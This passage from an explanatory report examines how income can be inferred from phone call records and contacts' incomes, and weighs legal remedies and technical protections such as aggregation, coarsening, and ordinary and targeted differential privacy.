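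The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

Yolanda's lender would have trouble with all three. It would have to defend judging her by her relatives' incomes and show that income predicts repayment. Even the best Mexican models might be too unreliable, and the income models from Malawi and Togo certainly would be.

The German statute quoted in the SCHUFA judgment lets lenders use a score only if its inputs are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and it forbids scores based entirely on a person's address. A score computed only from the cell towers near someone's home would come close to breaking the address rule.

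The proposal's conditions can conflict. Contacts' incomes make the estimates much more accurate, so a regulator that insisted on reliability would push companies towards the data that are hardest to defend as an acceptable basis. Somebody would have to decide how much accuracy justifies judging people by their families, because the word "reasonable" doesn't specify it.

It is also less clear than in 2019 that Europe needs a new right. Wachter and Mittelstadt found that people lacked power to contest a score, and the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments have since given them much of it. But the judgments don't require a score to be justified in advance. Yolanda has to be refused, ask why and complain before anyone examines whether her relatives' incomes should have counted.

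Salomé Viljoen raises a deeper objection to individual data rights in general in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that data about one person are valuable largely because they reveal something about others, so giving each person control over their own data leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Yolanda could win her challenge and get a new score, but the operator could still use Óscar's income to rate everyone else he talks to. A ban like India's doesn't depend on anyone discovering the inference and complaining, but it also prevents reliable borrowers who have no credit history from using their call logs to get a loan.

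## Technical protections and what each one stops

Operators and researchers can also protect people by altering the records or restricting access to them. But most of these protections are designed to stop an outsider from finding a particular person in a dataset, and they do less to stop a company that holds the records from estimating that person's income.

| Protection | What goes in | What comes out | What someone can still do |
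|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Call records with phone numbers | The same records under codes | Estimate incomes as before, and sometimes re-identify people |
| Area totals | Everyone's records | Counts for each area | Compare totals to isolate one person |
| Coarser times and places | Exact times and towers | Days and municipalities | Estimate income from who calls whom |
| Question-and-answer access | An outsider's program | Only the program's answer | Ask for the income estimate itself |
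| Differential privacy | Everyone's records | Statistics or a model with random noise | Run the model on anyone whose records they hold |
| Targeted differential privacy | A table of each person's phone use | The same table with noise | Estimate who is poor, which is its purpose |

### Codes and area totals

Replacing phone numbers with codes doesn't make the income estimates any less accurate, because the Beta method and a random forest only need each code to stand for the same person throughout. An operator could block the inference by giving every call a new code, but then nobody could use the records for studies that follow a phone over time.

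Publishing only totals removes the individual records, but subtracting one total from another can sometimes reveal one person's data. Suppose an operator publishes the estimated number of high earners around each tower every month. The count for one tower rises from 212 to 213 in a month when Elena moved there and nothing else changed. Anyone who knows about the move learns that the operator classifies her as a high earner. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* warns that totals by tower or district give no formal guarantee of privacy.

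### Coarser times and places

An operator can also blur the records by replacing the tower with a larger area and the exact time with a longer period. Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested this on a month of calls by 1.4 million people in one metropolitan region. They calculated how much of a person's data an attacker must already know to single out that person's record and read the rest. They also asked 32 researchers to rate how useful the data was from 1 to 10.

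Making the records less precise, from postcode and hour to municipality and day, raised the share of a person's data that the attacker needed from 7% to 51%, but lowered the researchers' usefulness rating from 9.3 to 4.0. When times were already cut to the day, going from districts to municipalities raised the share needed from 29% to 51% and hardly changed the usefulness.

The researchers were rating how useful the data would be for work on health, transport and national statistics. Coarsening would harm income inference much less, because the Beta method uses neither times nor places, and call and text records were nearly enough on their own in the four-country study by Aiken and colleagues. Records too coarse for tracking an epidemic could therefore still be good enough to estimate incomes.

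### Sending the question to the data

The holder of records can keep them and let outsiders send in a program that returns only its result. In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) built a system of this kind in which each person has their own data store. Through a part of the system called SafeAnswers, a music service, for example, can install a small program in the store. The program reads the data the user has allowed it to read, works out which song to play next and sends back only the title.

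They tried it in a study that monitored people's mental health through their phones for a month. Participants rated their comfort with the data collection 4 out of 5 on average. A second study, with 70 young parents in Trento, was under way when they published.

A personal store that answers questions without releasing the call records protects well against a service that needs one harmless fact and would otherwise copy the whole call history. It doesn't protect against the question "Does this person have a high income?", because the answer reveals what the records imply about income. A service that can ask many narrow questions might also reconstruct the records, so somebody has to check what each program asks and how often. The phone operator still has its own copy of the records.

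### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one person's data. A randomised program A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results E,

P(A(X) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(X′) ∈ E) + δ

With δ = 0, replacing Hugo's record with someone else's can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 55 for ε = 4, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A δ above 0 allows a small exception to this limit, and analysts usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data.

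A program can meet the definition by adding random noise to its results. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023) added it to daily counts of trips between areas, which they computed from the records of about 7 million phone users in Afghanistan. The median error for provinces was 6 trips, or 2.5%, at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 1.

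They then simulated pandemics in which officials decide each day whether to impose restrictions in each area, and checked how often the noisy counts led to the same decision as the true ones:

| ε | Same decision, provinces | Same decision, districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

Results were worse for districts because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more. A poverty map would have the same problem with small villages.

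The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what ε covers as well as its value. In these tests ε covered a single trip, so someone who made 60 trips at ε = 0.1 each would have a combined ε of 6. That allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of up to about 400 depending on whether the person's data is included. When Kohli and colleagues protected all of each person's trips together, the error in one estimate of how many people had fled a battle rose from about 2% to between 15% and 18%, although the error fell slightly in a Rwandan test. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for judging such guarantees, partly because a software vendor may promise that re-identification is impossible.

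Call networks are harder to protect than ordinary tables. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) lists the large effect one person's data can have on the result as one of the main difficulties. For instance, removing Elena from the records also changes the call totals of her five contacts, so a program must add more noise to hide whether she was in the records.

### Flipping the contacts' labels

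A bank could apply differential privacy to its clients' incomes before it gives them to an operator. For each client, it flips the label from "high" to "low" or the reverse with probability

1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the method flips a label with probability 27%. Hugo's label is therefore "high" with probability 73% if his income is high and 27% if it is low. The ratio is e, or about 2.7, so the method satisfies the definition of differential privacy exactly, with δ = 0. It resembles the approach described in OpenDP's *The Local Model*, where people add noise to their own data before anyone collects them.

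If the operator takes a majority vote over a user's nine contacts and seven of them are high earners, the true labels always give "high", while randomly flipped labels give "high" 81% of the time. If only five of the nine are high earners, the flipped labels give "high" 57% of the time.

To see how well the vote identifies the user's own income group, suppose again that each contact independently has a 66% chance of being in it:

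| ε | Labels flipped | A contact's label is correct | The vote is correct about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 68% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 82% |
| No flipping | 0% | 100% | 84% |

At ε = 1, the operator can't be sure of any contact's income, but it can still guess the user's income group slightly more accurately from nine noisy labels than from one true label (68% against 66%), because some of the flips cancel out in the vote. The vote would be less accurate in practice, since real contacts are not independent. Flipping would probably hurt the Beta method more for a user who makes 30 calls to one friend, because a single flip would turn all 30 calls into evidence for the wrong group.

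The bank must also randomize each label only once and keep the result. If it randomized Hugo's true label again every month and sent the operator each new version, the most common label after nine months would be correct 93% of the time, and the combined ε would be 9.

### Why a private model can still score Elena

Differential privacy protects the people whose data go into a calculation, but not the people to whom a company later applies the result.

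If researchers had trained the Rwandan wealth model with differential privacy, it would reveal very little about any one respondent's answers. But it would still estimate Elena's wealth about as accurately as an unprotected model, unless the added noise had obscured the patterns linking phone use to wealth.

The same misunderstanding came up in a dispute over the US census. Critics used census data to guess the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The guesses were as accurate with differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and the critics concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, reply that the method protected the census respondents and was meant to preserve general patterns, such as the link between smoking and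 cancer. They are right about the respondents, but the method doesn't stop anyone from using such patterns to guess a voter's ethnicity.

The same applies to guesses based on other people's records. Han and Wang point out in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy assumes such guesses are not violations. An operator could therefore learn something about Hugo's income from his contacts' labels even if the bank had flipped or withheld his own.

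People in the training data may not be fully protected either. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) studied attackers who know part of a training record and try to fill in a sensitive value. Attackers who saw only the model's outputs rarely learned anything they couldn't have guessed from general statistics. But those who could inspect the model's internals identified some people they would otherwise have missed, and differentially private training didn't prevent this.

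An operator could instead apply differential privacy to the score, treating Elena's own call records as the data to protect. But this protects her only by making the score unreliable. Suppose a program should label her "poor" 99% of the time if her records look poor and 1% of the time if they look rich. With δ = 0, the definition requires

0.99 ≤ e^ε × 0.01

so ε must be at least 4.6. At ε = 1, a program that is equally reliable in both cases can match the unprotected label at most 73% of the time, the same as a flipped label.

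### Targeted differential privacy

An aid programme has to tell poor people from richer ones, which ordinary differential privacy makes difficult. Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, propose a weaker standard that allows it. They scale each person's features so that no two people are more than a distance of 2 apart. Any given output must then stay about equally likely when one person's features change by at most B. At B = 2 this is ordinary differential privacy. At a small B, an agency can't determine exactly how many calls a person makes at night, but it can still tell them apart from someone who uses the phone very differently.

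To produce such data, the operator

1. multiplies each person's features by a random grid of −1s, 0s and 1s, which spreads them over 10,000 numbers
2. adds random noise to these numbers
3. calculates how the original features vary together, and adds noise to that too
4. uses the result of step 3 to convert the 10,000 numbers back into the original number of features.

The agency receives the noisy features, adds the known incomes or credit ratings of some people and trains a model as usual.

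Kohli and Blumenstock tested the method on two datasets. For Togo, they used penalised linear regression on ten features of 4,201 subscribers to predict consumption, selected the poorest 29%, and scaled the errors up to the country's 4.95 million adults. For a Nigerian lender that makes loans of about $10, they used logistic regression on 15 features of 20,788 people to predict who was a low-risk borrower. They repeated each setting 50 times.

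| Protection | Togo: extra poor people missed | Togo: accuracy lost | Nigeria: profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (B = 0.25 in Togo, 0.1 in Nigeria) | 2,000 | About 0.1 points | 12% |
| Ordinary differential privacy (ε about 4 in Togo, 3 in Nigeria) | 115,000 | 4.7 points | 430% |
| k-anonymity, k = 2 | 240,000 | 9.7 points | 476% |

The last method, k-anonymity, makes each record identical to at least k − 1 others, so here every person shares a record with at least one other person. In Togo, ordinary differential privacy would have made the programme miss another 8% of the 1.4 million poorest adults, while the targeted version would have made it miss another 0.1%. With B below 0.25, the model did slightly better than with no noise, perhaps because a little noise reduces overfitting.

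In Nigeria, ordinary differential privacy and k-anonymity each reduced accuracy by about 16%. A lender that lost more than 100% of its profit would lose money. The calculation may overstate the loss, because it assumes that defaulters repay nothing and counts missed revenue from wrongly refused borrowers as a loss. The risk labels also came from the lender's own credit score, so the test measures how well a model can reproduce that score.

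The researchers measured privacy with three kinds of attack, each scored from 0 (no protection) to 1. In Togo, the targeted version scored 12.6% lower than ordinary differential privacy against singling out one person's row, and 3.4% lower against reconstructing missing features. The researchers report that protection against singling out rose by 8,480% compared with the original data. Since scores can't exceed 1, the original data must have scored below 0.012, and from such a low starting point even a small gain is a large percentage increase.

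In the third attack, someone tries to tell which of two datasets produced the output. The targeted version scored only 0.07, compared with 0.84 for ordinary differential privacy. This score is the most informative of the three because it follows from the mathematics, while the other two show only that the particular attacks the researchers tried did badly. The paper's rule for converting the targeted guarantee into an ordinary one gives ε = 32 and δ = 1 for the Togo settings, and a guarantee with δ = 1 puts no limit on what the output can reveal.

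In the paper's second attack, "attribute inference", the attacker tries to infer features of phone use, not income. The agency still estimates every subscriber's consumption almost as accurately as before. Targeted differential privacy therefore protects the details of Elena's phone use from the agency, but not her economic position. The guarantee also treats each person's row as separate, although a call between Hugo and Elena affects both rows.

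*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) considers a different danger, that other people could learn who is poor from who receives aid. It uses joint differential privacy, which lets a person's data affect their own result but requires everyone else's results to stay almost the same if that data changes. In one version, a program calculates a noisy cut-off and tells each person privately whether they fall below it. Even if all the other applicants compared their results, they would learn little about the remaining one. This could help the Togolese villagers who feared their neighbours' envy, but not someone who doesn't want the government to score them.

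### Ties that nobody disclosed

Withholding the communication graph and releasing only data on each person's behavior may not fully block the contact-based methods. People who know each other often behave alike, so an analyst may be able to infer some of the missing links.

*When Behavioral Data Betray Users* (Leng et al., 2026) tested this with public Yelp reviews from Louisiana and Pennsylvania. The attacker recovered about half of the true social ties while wrongly flagging 10% of the pairs with no tie, and more than 60% of the true ties while wrongly flagging 20% of those pairs.

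Most of the flagged pairs could still be strangers. Among 1,000 users with five ties each, there are 2,500 ties and 499,500 possible pairs. An attacker who misses half of the ties and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would find 1,250 real ties and flag 49,700 false ones, so about 2% of the flagged pairs would be real.

That can be enough for a fraudster who sends messages pretending to be the victim's friend. In their appendix, Leng and colleagues assume that one in ten messages that impersonate a real contact succeeds and brings in $581. A campaign of 10,000 messages then breaks even if roughly 1 to 2% of them impersonate a real contact. Using ties inferred from the Yelp data, they estimate a return of 109% on 500 messages and 1,098% on 10,000.

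Two proposed defences have differential privacy guarantees. One adds noise directly to the table of users' actions. The other adds noise to a compressed description of the users and their ties, then generates a new table from it. Both made users' ties harder to infer. Under the main settings, small fraud campaigns lost money and large ones earned much less.

The study didn't use phone records or estimate incomes, and links that are wrong 98% of the time would be a poor basis for guessing someone's income from their contacts. But an analyst could keep only the most likely links, or combine them with other evidence, so leaving out the graph is not a complete defence.

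### What one person can do

Elena can refuse to let a lending app read her call log, object to her operator's use of her records where the law allows it, and ask her bank not to share her income. She can also move her calls to an internet app, but the missing calls could lower her estimated income and lead a lender to refuse her a loan.

If Elena withdrew her income from the bank's file, it would protect Hugo and Inés more than her. To stop the operator from using her contacts' incomes, she would also need everyone she calls whose income is in the file to withdraw, and she may not know which of her contacts those are.

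Many people remain exposed even when large numbers of clients withdraw. When a bank serves 10% of the population, a user with 24 independent contacts has a 92% chance of knowing at least one client. About 72% of clients would have to withdraw to bring the chance of knowing one who remains below one half. If the bank had to ask for permission first and 5% of its clients agreed, the chance of knowing one who agreed would be 11%.
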